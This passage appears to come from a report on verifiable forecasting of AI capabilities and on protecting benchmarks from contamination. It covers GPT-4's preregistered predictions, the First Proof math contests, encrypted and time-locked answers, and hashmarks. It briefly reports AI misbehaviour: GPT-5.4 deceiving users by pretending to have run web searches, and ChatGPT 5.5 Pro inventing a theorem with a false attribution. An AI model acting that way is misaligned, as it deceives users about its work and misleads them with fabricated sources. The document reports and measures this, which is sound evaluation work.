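OpenAI therefore predicted a different quantity from the one most readers saw. GPT-4's headline score on HumanEval, 67.0%, was an ordinary average over the whole benchmark. The predictions were for averages of logarithms within buckets of problems, and the buckets excluded the hardest problems.

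Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to predict than scores on programming tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that models put on the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30%. It gets the question right if every wrong option has a lower probability, but wrong if one of them has 35%. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the individual wrong options as well as that of the right one.

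### What outsiders could verify

OpenAI wrote that it had registered the HumanEval predictions "before training completed, using only information available prior to training". This is weaker than registering them before training began, because OpenAI could have filed them in the last week of training. Readers have to trust that it used nothing learned from the run.

The GPT-4 report does not include a copy or hash of the registered predictions, an independent timestamp, or the place where OpenAI registered them. Readers received the predictions and the results together, after OpenAI had finished the model.

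The GPT-4 Technical Report showed results for only one of the six buckets, the third easiest, where GPT-4 scored close to the prediction. It said the predictions for the other five were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored below the prediction on the easiest problems. It did not say by how much. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI picked this bucket for the graph before or after seeing which fit best, though there is no sign that it misreported anything.

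OpenAI also noted that some abilities are hard to forecast this way. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecast that extended the earlier decline would have predicted the wrong direction.

Private registration remains common, and some researchers acknowledge its limits. In *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026), the team hashed its plan on its own machines and described this evidence as "local". The electricity prices it was predicting were already public when it hashed the plan, so readers have to trust that the team had not looked at them.

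That plan did include useful rules for how to word the conclusions, and GPT-4's report mentions no such rules. The team wanted to know whether a language model could improve forecasts by reading notices. They agreed in advance that if most of the improvement came at times without notices, they would have to say that the notices could not explain the improvement. Rules like this make it harder to find a flattering interpretation once the results are in.

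### OpenAI's forecasts after GPT-4

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped other developers would do the same. This would have fixed the problem with timing. But OpenAI did not promise to publish the predictions, so it could have kept its word without anyone outside knowing. It has since trained several large models, including GPT-4.5, which OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* calls its "largest and most knowledgeable model yet". It is unclear whether OpenAI registered predictions for them.

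OpenAI continued to predict loss. According to *GPT 4.5*, a researcher's notes on a talk about that model, OpenAI staff said they could predict its loss reliably but called the resulting gains in common sense and nuance mysterious.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss curve. It runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Both curves record finished models rather than forecasts, but other people could now extend them and register predictions for the next models.

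Such predictions would miss much of what makes recent models better. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of his figures, including scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses:

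| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. A perfect forecast of loss would have put GPT-4.5 well ahead of o3, but o3 scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

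Forecasts based on compute have a similar weakness. Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The formulas used to forecast GPT-4's performance would therefore have predicted that GPT-5 would perform worse than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI researchers did preregister a different kind of prediction in 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimated how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT, in 20 categories such as deceiving users about its use of tools. They took earlier conversations between users and GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user's message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. The rate of misbehaviour in these replies was the forecast. They filed a public plan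 in March and amended it in April. After the model's release, they updated their method, then froze the forecasts before looking at the real-world data.

The forecasts were more accurate than estimates from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts in six of the nine categories where the team could compare them. But they were no more accurate than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. Williams and colleagues plainly reported that one of their three preregistered hypotheses had failed. However, their forecasts were about the behaviour of a finished model, so they do not show whether its test scores came from contamination.

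Regulators ask for a looser kind of forecast in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code from July 2025. They ask companies that sign its safety chapter to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. Companies can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and have to explain their assumptions, but they don't have to predict benchmark scores. The estimates are part of a safety framework that companies give to the EU's AI Office, so they are a commitment to a regulator more than to the public.

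### Formulas that anyone could check

Publishing a forecast in full is the simplest way to commit to it. The forecaster doesn't need a salt or a hash, and can't hide a failed prediction by never revealing it. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) published formulas for predicting the scores of future models.

The researchers collected the scores of 77 public models on eight common benchmarks, rather than training models of their own. The models came from 21 families, such as the different sizes of Llama 2. Because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, the researchers could compress the eight scores into three numbers that captured about 97% of the variation. The first number, roughly a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80% by itself.

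They then fitted S-shaped curves that related these numbers to performance on other tasks. Some were tasks on which models had seemed to improve suddenly, such as unscrambling words or multiplying two-digit numbers. For multiplication, the curve is equivalent to this formula:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 1.62 MMLU + 1.95 ARC-C + 0.55 HellaSwag − 0.63 Winogrande + 0.14 TruthfulQA + 6.80 XWinograd + 6.52 HumanEval − 8.00

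*p* is the predicted accuracy, and each benchmark name on the right stands for a model's score on it, between 0 and 1. The formula leaves out the eighth benchmark, GSM8K, because it is itself a test of arithmetic. For Llama 2 70B, the right-hand side comes to 2.01, which gives a predicted accuracy of 88%. For the smaller Llama 2 7B, it comes to −0.27, which gives 43%.

Ruan and colleagues published the formulas in the first version of their paper in May 2024 and promised to report on their accuracy four months later. They posted the paper on a public preprint server that keeps dated versions, so readers did not have to rely on the team's word for the date. By 1 September they had tested the formulas on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B.

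The predictions for the apparently sudden abilities held up well. Those for grade-school arithmetic were reasonable when models wrote out their reasoning. When models answered directly, the predictions were "a bit off" but still better than those based on compute. The team also reported good results on three harder benchmarks from a newer leaderboard, but it had fitted new formulas for those, so they are not part of the preregistered test.

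The preregistration had two limitations. It gave formulas but no threshold for success, which leaves phrases such as "a bit off" open to interpretation. And the formulas predict a model's score on one test from its scores on others, so nobody can use them until the model exists. Llama 3.1 405B came out two months after the paper, and Meta may well have begun training it before the researchers published anything.

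### Forecasts of agents for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast how well the best AI agents (models that use software tools over many steps) would do in January 2026. Their only input was the date.

They first fitted a straight line to the Chatbot Arena ratings of leading models over time, then an S-shaped curve from a model's rating to its score on a benchmark. To choose this method, they compared six alternatives on data from 38 existing models, each time hiding the newer models and trying to predict their scores. The chosen method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points. A method based on the general-ability number of Ruan and colleagues did slightly better, at 8.2 points, but it required benchmark scores that were not always available for the leading models.

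The team made separate forecasts for a simple harness and for the best publicly known one, because the choice of harness strongly affects the score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the team's simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple harness | January 2026, best harness | Date of reaching a high score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
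| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (computer security) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (AI research; 1 = expert level) | 0.73 | no forecast | 1 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The paper assumes the best harness for its dates, except for RE-Bench. It also shows why a forecast needs one official version, since its abstract gives 54% and 87% for SWE-bench Verified while its list of contributions gives 55% and 85%.

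In January 2026, the leading model on SWE-bench Verified was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a score of 80.9%. The best-harness forecast of 87% was about six points too high, which is within the method's usual error and a respectable result for a straight line and an S-curve drawn eleven months earlier. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of the work, had reported that some of the team thought the estimates were too low, because models were learning to use more compute while answering. Checking the 54% forecast would require running the newer models in the same simple harness, with its limits of 50 messages and 2 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

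The faults that led OpenAI to abandon SWE-bench Verified a month later make this comparison less reliable. Leaked solutions would raise scores, while faulty tests would lower them. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed that a good enough agent could reach 100%, so faulty tests alone could explain part of the shortfall. The near match between 87% and 80.9% may be partly due to errors that cancelled out.

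### What a registered forecast should contain

A forecast is easy to defend afterwards if it leaves out details. The two scores for o3, 25% and 10%, would have supported quite different verdicts on a forecast of "about 20% on FrontierMath". A useful registration for an imaginary model might contain the following:

| Item | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version | A hash of the exact set of 500 problems | Switching to an easier subset |
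| Harness | A hash of the software, and one attempt per problem | Trying several harnesses and reporting the best |
| Compute | The planned training compute, and a spending limit per problem | Buying a higher score with more computation |
| Date and event | The first public release before 1 July 2027 | Waiting for a model that fits |
| Probabilities | A 45% chance of a score between 80% and 90% | Claiming success for any nearby result |
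| Scoring rule | The logarithmic rule below | Choosing a measure of accuracy afterwards |
| Exceptions | What happens if the developer cancels the model or someone corrects the test | Discarding awkward results |

Training plans often change, so a good forecast also includes a formula for the expected score at different amounts of compute. With GPT-4's curves, OpenAI could have stopped the run halfway and still read off a prediction for the compute it had used.

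The scoring rule should reward forecasters for stating what they believe. The logarithmic rule does this with a penalty of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to the range containing the result. The best SWE-bench Verified score in January 2026 was 80.9%, which falls between 80% and 90%. Suppose three people had made the following forecasts for that score.

| Forecaster | Below 70% | 70–80% | 80–90% | 90% or more | Penalty |
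|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10% | 25% | 45% | 20% | −ln(0.45) = 0.80 |
| Bold | 1% | 2% | 7% | 90% | −ln(0.07) = 2.66 |
| No opinion | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | −ln(0.25) = 1.39 |

The bold forecaster does worse than the one with no opinion. If the cautious forecaster really holds the beliefs in the table, her expected penalty is 1.26. If she instead put 80% on the 80–90% range to look more decisive, with 5%, 10% and 5% on the others, her expected penalty would rise to 1.57. A forecaster who gives the actual outcome zero probability receives an infinite penalty.

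The example also shows why the harness has to be fixed in advance. If the score had been one point lower, at 79.9%, the cautious forecaster's penalty would have been 1.39, no better than having no opinion. A small change in settings could easily change the score by that much. Narrower ranges, or a rule that gives partial credit for near misses, would make the result less sensitive to such changes.

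A forecast's penalty is hard to interpret without a baseline, as Williams and colleagues found when they did no better than assuming nothing would change. For benchmark scores, a natural baseline is a straight line through recent models' scores.

Forecasts of when an ability will appear also need to be checked for false alarms, because a forecaster who always predicts a breakthrough will eventually be right. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tests warning methods on 466 training runs of small models that learn a task abruptly. In some runs, the researchers deliberately prevented the model from acquiring the ability, so any warning would be a false alarm. The final system gave no false alarms in 18 such runs, but with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as 15%. One group of methods looked very strong in early experiments but failed its preregistered test.

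### When a surprise suggests contamination

If a model scores far above a careful forecast, contamination is one possible reason. The gap is stronger evidence of contamination when other explanations for the high score are less likely.

Suppose a forecaster predicts a score of 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the model scores 72%. If contamination adds 10 points when it occurs, that score is about 16 times as likely with contamination as without it. Someone who had thought there was a 10% chance of contamination should now put it at about 65%.

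A third possibility is that the developer found a better training method or harness that also adds 10 points. If the same person had thought this 30% likely, the surprising score raises the probability of contamination from 10% to only 23%, and a better method or harness becomes the most likely explanation at 69%. The score alone cannot distinguish between the two, because either would produce the same result.

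Such improvements are common. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified nearly doubled with a better harness and no change to the model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The change came around April 2024 and roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anyone who had forecast scores by extending the older trend would have found the scores of successive new models suspiciously high.

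Developers already compare new models with such trends, though for a different purpose. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the trend of its earlier models. The trend was rising by 13.6 points a year, so the gap equals less than four weeks of progress. Anthropic considered it within the normal range. An index that averages many benchmarks is also a poor detector of contamination, because a leak of one benchmark would hardly move the average.

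Forecasting scores on two versions of the same test, one public and one that the model cannot have seen, is more informative than forecasting one score. Better training or a better harness should raise both scores. If the forecast was 60% for each and the model scores 72% on the public version and 71% on the unseen one, contamination is an unlikely explanation, but if it scores 72% and 61%, contamination is the most likely explanation. The comparison of GSM8K with GSM1k used the same logic without a forecast. Registering predictions for both versions would also help check whether the new questions were easier or harder than expected.

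An accurate forecast also doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated. OpenAI searched GPT-4's pretraining data for benchmark questions and found about 25% of HumanEval, according to an appendix to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The search removed spaces and symbols, then looked for exact matches to three random 50-character strings from each problem, so it could miss copies with small changes. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on the whole benchmark and 65.58% without the flagged problems, which implies about 71% on the flagged ones. The gap is small, but its standard error is around eight points because only about 41 problems were flagged, so contamination could still have had a moderate effect.

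HumanEval was thus partly contaminated, yet OpenAI's forecasts for it were mostly accurate. This could happen if the smaller models had trained on the same leaked problems, because the curve fitted to their inflated scores would have included some benefit from contamination in its prediction for GPT-4. Comparing a forecast with the actual score can reveal contamination only if it is new to the large model or if its effect grows faster with model size than the curve predicts.

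Contamination can even make a model appear to fall short of its forecast. Ruan and colleagues' formula for predicting multiplication accuracy gives HumanEval a large weight. If memorised solutions had raised Llama 2 7B's HumanEval score from 13% to 73%, its predicted accuracy at multiplication would have risen from 43% to 97%. The model would have been no better at multiplying, so its actual result would have been far below the prediction.

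## First Proof: public questions with encrypted answers

When a model scores far above its forecast, contamination is one of several possible explanations. Using a test with unpublished answers removes most of that doubt, but outsiders then have to trust that the test's authors know the answers. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tried to address both problems by publishing its questions along with encrypted answers, which can be read only with a secret key.

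*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released ten research questions on 5 February 2026. The team of eleven mathematicians took the questions from their own work. Most of the questions were lemmas, the intermediate steps toward a larger theorem. One is whether every network contains a fairly large group of points with only weak links among themselves. Each question had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system, including one that searched the internet, until the team released the key to the encrypted answers on 13 February. The mathematician Terence Tao, who was not on the team, wrote that the experiment revived a practice from the era of Gauss, when mathematicians posted encrypted proofs before revealing them.

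One motive was distrust of company announcements. Daniel Spielman of Yale, a member of the team, told Scientific American that almost all the papers about people using language models come from employees of the companies that make the models.

### Trials before the release

Over a few weeks the team tried about 20 candidate questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Pro and, once it was available, GPT-5.2 Pro, to find the boundary between what the models could and could not solve. The team rejected any question for which a model found an existing answer that the team had not known about. The best public systems struggled with many of the final ten questions when given one attempt at each and no follow-up.

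In these trials, the team sent many of the questions to Google and OpenAI, the two companies that later announced results. The team had turned off the setting that shares conversations for training, but Google still kept the text for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. The team read Google's terms as allowing it to keep conversations for up to three years if its human reviewers had read them. There is no sign that either company looked at the questions early. The team tried to keep the answers private, so a leak of the questions would have given a company more time to work on them but would not have revealed the solutions.

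### What OpenAI and Google submitted

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated 20 February, lists five attempts (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) as having a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had at first included problem 2 but withdrew it after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

Google DeepMind attempted the problems with Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reported that it had solved problems 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10, according to most of the experts who assessed them. The experts disagreed only about problem 8.

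Between them, the companies had apparently solved eight of the ten problems, though only three appear on both lists. These counts are unofficial. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explained in *First Proof Second Batch* that the organisers did not grade the first round or enforce any rules for it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a survey from November, still gives "about 5" for OpenAI and six for Aletheia.

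OpenAI's five are also hard to attribute to a model alone. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. They also asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented, passed drafts back and forth between it and ChatGPT, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. OpenAI acknowledged all this and said the process was "not as clean as we would like". The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* called the human prompting rule-breaking. That is a little harsh, since the organisers had requested complete transcripts but not required them. They had, however, set out to learn what AI could do without an expert's help.

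OpenAI did not give the number of attempts, which affects the chance of getting a correct proof. If a model has a 20% chance of proving a result on each try, five independent tries will produce at least one correct proof 67% of the time. Someone still has to pick out a correct proof, which takes expertise in research mathematics.

OpenAI also kept training the model while the questions were public, instead of freezing it for the test. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, said the model solved problems 9 and 10 at the start and became able to solve at least three more as training continued. OpenAI could not have trained on the official solutions, which were still encrypted, but it kept trying newer versions of the model on the same ten questions.

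### Which came first, the answers or the key

OpenAI posted its attempts at midnight Pacific time, at the end of 13 February. According to Scientific American, the official answers were due to become readable just before midnight on the 13th, so the posting time does not establish that OpenAI had finished before their release. Feng and colleagues submitted their paper on 24 February, eleven days after the answers were due. They wrote that Aletheia had solved the problems within the allowed time, but the submission date cannot confirm this.

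A hash published before the deadline would have let either company prove that it had its solutions by then, without revealing them to anyone else. OpenAI's account of its submissions and the abstract of Google's paper do not mention one. The evidence that the companies worked independently of the official solutions is therefore indirect. OpenAI could hardly have written up ten attempts in the minutes after the key appeared, and a company copying the official solutions would not have got problem 2 wrong.

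The Ramanujan Machine, a project that uses computers to find mathematical conjectures, handled this better in a later contest. The website for its 2026 challenge lists each entry's SHA-256 hash and its submission time to the second. The organisers, not the entrants, list the times, so a reader who trusts the organisers can check whether an entry changed afterwards.

### What the encrypted file proved

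Once the key was public, anyone who had downloaded the encrypted file could confirm that the team had written its solutions before the contest began. The mathematicians could not have asked questions they were unable to answer and then borrowed solutions from the entries, or quietly revised their own proofs. The evidence was weaker for people who had not downloaded the file, because the file was hosted on the project's own website. Printing a hash of the file in the preprint would have tied it to the preprint's independent date.

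Encryption hides a document, but it does not always prevent the author from later claiming that the document said something else. For example, a very simple cipher adds a secret digit to each digit of the message and keeps only the last digit of each sum. With the key 385, a forecast of 62.4%, written as 624, becomes 909. If the model then scores 71.0%, the forecaster can claim that the key was 299, which decrypts 909 to 710. The forecaster could do this for any three-digit score, because there is always a key that decrypts 909 to it.

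Modern ciphers use a key much shorter than the file, so an author cannot come up with a key afterwards that decrypts the file to a different answer. But with some of the most common ciphers, including AES-GCM, which protects much of the web's traffic, an author can prepare in advance a file that decrypts to two different documents. AES-GCM stretches the key into a stream of random-looking bits and combines them with the document. The author picks two keys and builds the encrypted file so that key 1 turns the first half into document A and key 2 turns the second half into document B. Each key turns the other half into gibberish, but with some care the author can hide the gibberish in a format such as PDF, whose viewers skip parts they don't need.

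AES-GCM also attaches a tag, a short checksum that the reader's software recomputes with the key, and the same tag has to be valid for both keys. The author leaves one block of the file, *x*, free for this purpose. The tags under the two keys are then

*a*₁*x* + *b*₁  and  *a*₂*x* + *b*₂

where *a*₁, *b*₁, *a*₂ and *b*₂ depend on the keys and the rest of the file, all of which the author knows. The tags are equal when

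*x* = (*b*₂ − *b*₁) / (*a*₁ − *a*₂)

The calculation uses a finite number system in which division works normally, so the author finds *x* almost instantly. Someone who inspected the decrypted file closely would notice the gibberish, but someone who just opened the PDF would not.

The author can easily remedy this by publishing a SHA-256 hash of the key alongside the encrypted file. The hash commits the author to one key, and that key decrypts the file to only one document. The key is already long and random, so it needs no salt.

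The trick would not have helped the First Proof team much. An author unsure of the answer to one of its several yes-or-no questions could in principle have prepared a document for each answer, but each document had to contain a proof, and a false statement has no correct proof. The danger is greater for tests whose answer keys contain only short answers, but their authors can publish hashes of those answers instead.

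### Encryption that opens on a schedule

The contest also depended on the team releasing the key when it had promised to. Time-lock encryption removes this dependence. A system called tlock does it with the drand network, which signs a new random value every few seconds. The author locks a file so that the network's signature for a chosen future round will open it:

1. The network's secret signing key is a number *s*, which its members hold in shares. Its public key is *P* = *sG*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Computing *sG* from *s* is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *s* from *sG*.
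2. Each round number corresponds to a known point *Q*. When the round arrives, the network publishes the signature *sQ*.
3. The author picks a random number *r*, publishes *rG*, and uses the value *e*(*P*, *Q*)ʳ to lock the file. Here *e* is a pairing, a function for which *e*(*aX*, *bY*) = *e*(*X*, *Y*)ᵃᵇ.
4. After the round, anyone can compute *e*(*rG*, *sQ*). This equals *e*(*G*, *Q*)ʳˢ, which is the same value the author used, so the file opens.

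The author can discard *r* and doesn't need to be available when the file is opened. The file doesn't have to be registered with the network, which publishes its signatures anyway. This also solves the problem of two openings. The author never supplies a key, and each round has only one valid signature, so a file locked to a stated round can open to only one document.

Time-locking can also force disclosure, which an ordinary commitment cannot. If a forecaster time-locked 1,001 predictions under different names, all of them would open on the same day. Scale AI could have time-locked GSM1k to open on its final release date. OpenAI and Google could have posted time-locked copies of their proofs before First Proof's deadline, set to open an hour after it.

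The method still requires some trust in the network. If enough of its members colluded, they could open the file early, and if the network shut down before the release date, nobody could open it. An author could also encrypt nonsense, and readers wouldn't find out until the file was opened.

### The second batch: March to June 2026

The first round's main problems were in judging the entries and had little to do with encryption. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some entries were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done. For the second round, the organisers set up a nonprofit foundation, ran every entry themselves and recruited 30 expert referees.

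Each entry had to be a program that called models available to the public by 28 May, the day testing began. This meant a company could no longer enter a model it was still training, although it could in principle update one already on sale. The program received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its proofs, with no human help. First Proof published the code, logs, proofs and referee reports on 10 June.

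The organisers also tightened their own trials in April by testing candidate problems on several models through a service that promised not to retain the text. They left out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because it was not available on those terms. They dropped two candidates whose answers followed quickly from published work. None of the tested models solved any of the final ten problems. The set therefore leaned towards problems that are hard for AI, and scores on it are not an estimate of how much ordinary research AI can do.

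At least two referees graded each proof without knowing which system had written it. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Revisions counted as minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix the error and so saw no need to check the correction.

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
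| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | about $1,014 |

At least one system gave passing answers to seven of the ten problems. UCLA's harness cost 41 times as much as the single prompt and gave passing answers to the same five problems.

ProofCouncil's score depends on how one treats a technical failure. It returned nothing for problem 6 because of repeated errors from OpenAI's servers. *ProofCouncil* (2026), its developers' account, excludes that problem, which makes the result six out of nine. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the best system "six or seven" out of ten. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's passing answer to problem 6 came from a separate retry, which Abouzaid and colleagues disclosed in a footnote about running times. A rule on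 failed runs, set in advance, would have left each system with a single score.

The referees' reports also show that an unpublished problem can draw heavily on published work. Richard Schwartz contributed a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had recently proved, and predicted that an AI would have to find its own proof or translate his. The three systems that passed all followed his paper, and one reused its terminology and labels without citing it. On another problem, which no system passed, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem that matched the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author.

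Schwartz's prediction was one of the statements contributors wrote beforehand about the novelty, strategy and difficulty of their proofs. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang estimated a 40–50% chance that an advanced system would complete the hardest step of their problem, and none of the four systems did. If the chance were 45% and the systems independent, all four would fail about 9% of the time. But three of them relied on the same model, so their failures are only slight evidence that the estimate was too high.

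For the second batch, First Proof kept the problems private until the tests were over instead of relying on encrypted answers. It then published the problems with the solutions, the contributors' statements and the results. This protected the problems better, but outsiders have to trust the foundation that the statements came first. Publishing a timestamped hash of the solutions and statements in May would have provided evidence of this without revealing their contents. The foundation also accepts unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems it tests. These donors do not own the problems, whereas OpenAI owns those in FrontierMath.

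In June the organisers returned to the original format for a separate, informal experiment, publishing a few more problems and releasing each solution later. They again asked entrants for full transcripts and a record of the computing resources they used.

### The third batch: October 2026

The next formal round kept the same structure but allowed proofs of up to 12 pages, up from 8 in the second batch and 5 in the first. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems, including one from Anthropic and one built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. To discourage bluffing, referees now scored correctness from −1 to 1, with zero for no answer and 0.5 as the pass mark.

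First Proof (2026) announced the results on 14 October. ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra among other models, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that MerLean, an academic harness, solved four, Anthropic's Siege solved three and declined to answer five, and the Kimi system solved none. The scores are not entirely comparable, because ProofCouncil, GPT-6 Astra and MerLean could search the web, while Siege and the Kimi system could not.

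These scores are for the models of early October 2026 on one set of ten problems. First Proof said ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each solved two more than in the second batch. This implies that ProofCouncil had solved seven in that batch, but the second report records six passes and a blank. Either way, with only ten problems, all of them new, chance or an easier set could explain a gain of two.

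Each set can serve only once as an unseen test. After First Proof released the third batch's solutions, *Continual Graph Memory* ran its own harness on the problems. It took the sensible precautions of keeping the harness offline and removing the contributors' statements, which would have given away the intended answers. A second language model compared the results with the published solutions but did not check the proofs. The score is not comparable with those from October, when the solutions were still private and specialists read every proof.

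## Hashmarks and CapBencher: publishing a benchmark without its answer key

First Proof needed new questions for every round, but most benchmarks have to last for years, and researchers want to score their own models without sending every reply to an organiser. Hashmarks and CapBencher let them do this while withholding the true answers. A hashmark replaces each answer with its hash, so a developer can check a model's reply but cannot read the answer. CapBencher publishes a randomised version of each answer, which limits the expected score of an uncontaminated model, so a score well above that limit can reveal some kinds of contamination. An earlier, less ambitious proposal was to encrypt the test file and publish the key next to it.

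### Encrypting public test files

In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) advised researchers to put test data in a password-protected archive, such as a zip file, and post the password beside it. The password can be public because the archive only has to stop the automatic crawlers that collect training text. Ordinary compression isn't enough, because some crawlers unpack compressed files. They also recommended a licence that forbids altered copies, to discourage people from posting a decrypted version.

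The advice assumes that developers want clean tests and contaminate their models only by accident. A developer who wants to cheat can open the archive in seconds, and a careless user can undo the protection for everyone by uploading the plain text.

Researchers can also leak a test by publishing a model's responses to it. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), a study of small models on hard science questions, the team stored only hashes of its prompts to avoid republishing a restricted-access benchmark. But the models had restated the questions in their reasoning. A check before release found 5,669 matches with the benchmark's text in 198 files, and the team put the raw output under the same access terms as the benchmark.

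The harness for *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, keeps the solutions encrypted on disk and decrypts them only in memory. Users must agree not to send the material to any grading model whose provider might train on it. The developers also keep some questions private, and a model must be tested on them to appear on the leaderboard.

### How a hashmark works

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a protocol for hiding benchmark answers from people as well as crawlers. It is meant for tests of dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, where a published answer key would itself be a manual. The protocol resembles how websites check passwords. A site stores only the hash of each password, then hashes whatever a visitor types and compares the two.

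1. Experts write questions with short, exact answers. They hash each answer together with its question, and send the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer the ones they can, hash their answers in the same way and return the hashes.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes disagree. This requires no access to the answers themselves.
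4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions in plain text, with the hash of each answer.
5. A developer puts the questions to a model, hashes each reply with its question and counts the matches.

A hashmark marks an answer correct only if it is written exactly like the reference answer, so it can't grade a proof or an essay. Even for short answers, the rules have to fix spelling, capitals and units. If the question is which metal is liquid at room temperature, "mercury", "Mercury" and "Hg" produce three unrelated hashes, and only one can match. Bricman suggests asking for a chemical's standard name or its SMILES string, a way of writing a molecule's structure as a line of text. One molecule can have several valid SMILES strings, so the rules must also specify which to use.

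Outsiders also can't review the answer key for mistakes. The hash of a wrong answer looks like any other hash, and a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Agreement among experts makes errors in the key less likely, but it can't catch an error they share. Epoch AI eventually found faults in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, which suggests that this is a serious drawback.

### The cost of guessing an answer

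In a hashmark, the question acts as the salt. This prevents an attacker from hashing a list of likely answers once and using the results on every question. But the salt is public, so the attacker can still hash the list separately for each question.

Bricman's defence is a hash function that deliberately takes a lot of time and memory. With the paper's settings for argon2id, a function designed for passwords, one hash takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor and uses 100 MiB of memory. The memory requirement limits attackers who use graphics cards to compute many hashes at once. A card with 32 GB could hold only about 300 of these calculations at a time.

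Suppose the answer is a single English word and the attacker has a list of 50,000 candidates. The table compares argon2id with SHA-256 and with bcrypt, an older password function. The bcrypt speed comes from *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds* (maxdha, 2025), a forum post by a user trying to crack a password.

| Hash function | Hardware | Guesses | Time to try 50,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | One graphics card | 27 billion a second | 2 millionths of a second |
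| bcrypt, 1,024 rounds | One graphics card | 9,900 a second | 5 seconds |
| argon2id, Bricman's settings | One processor core | 1 a minute | 35 days |

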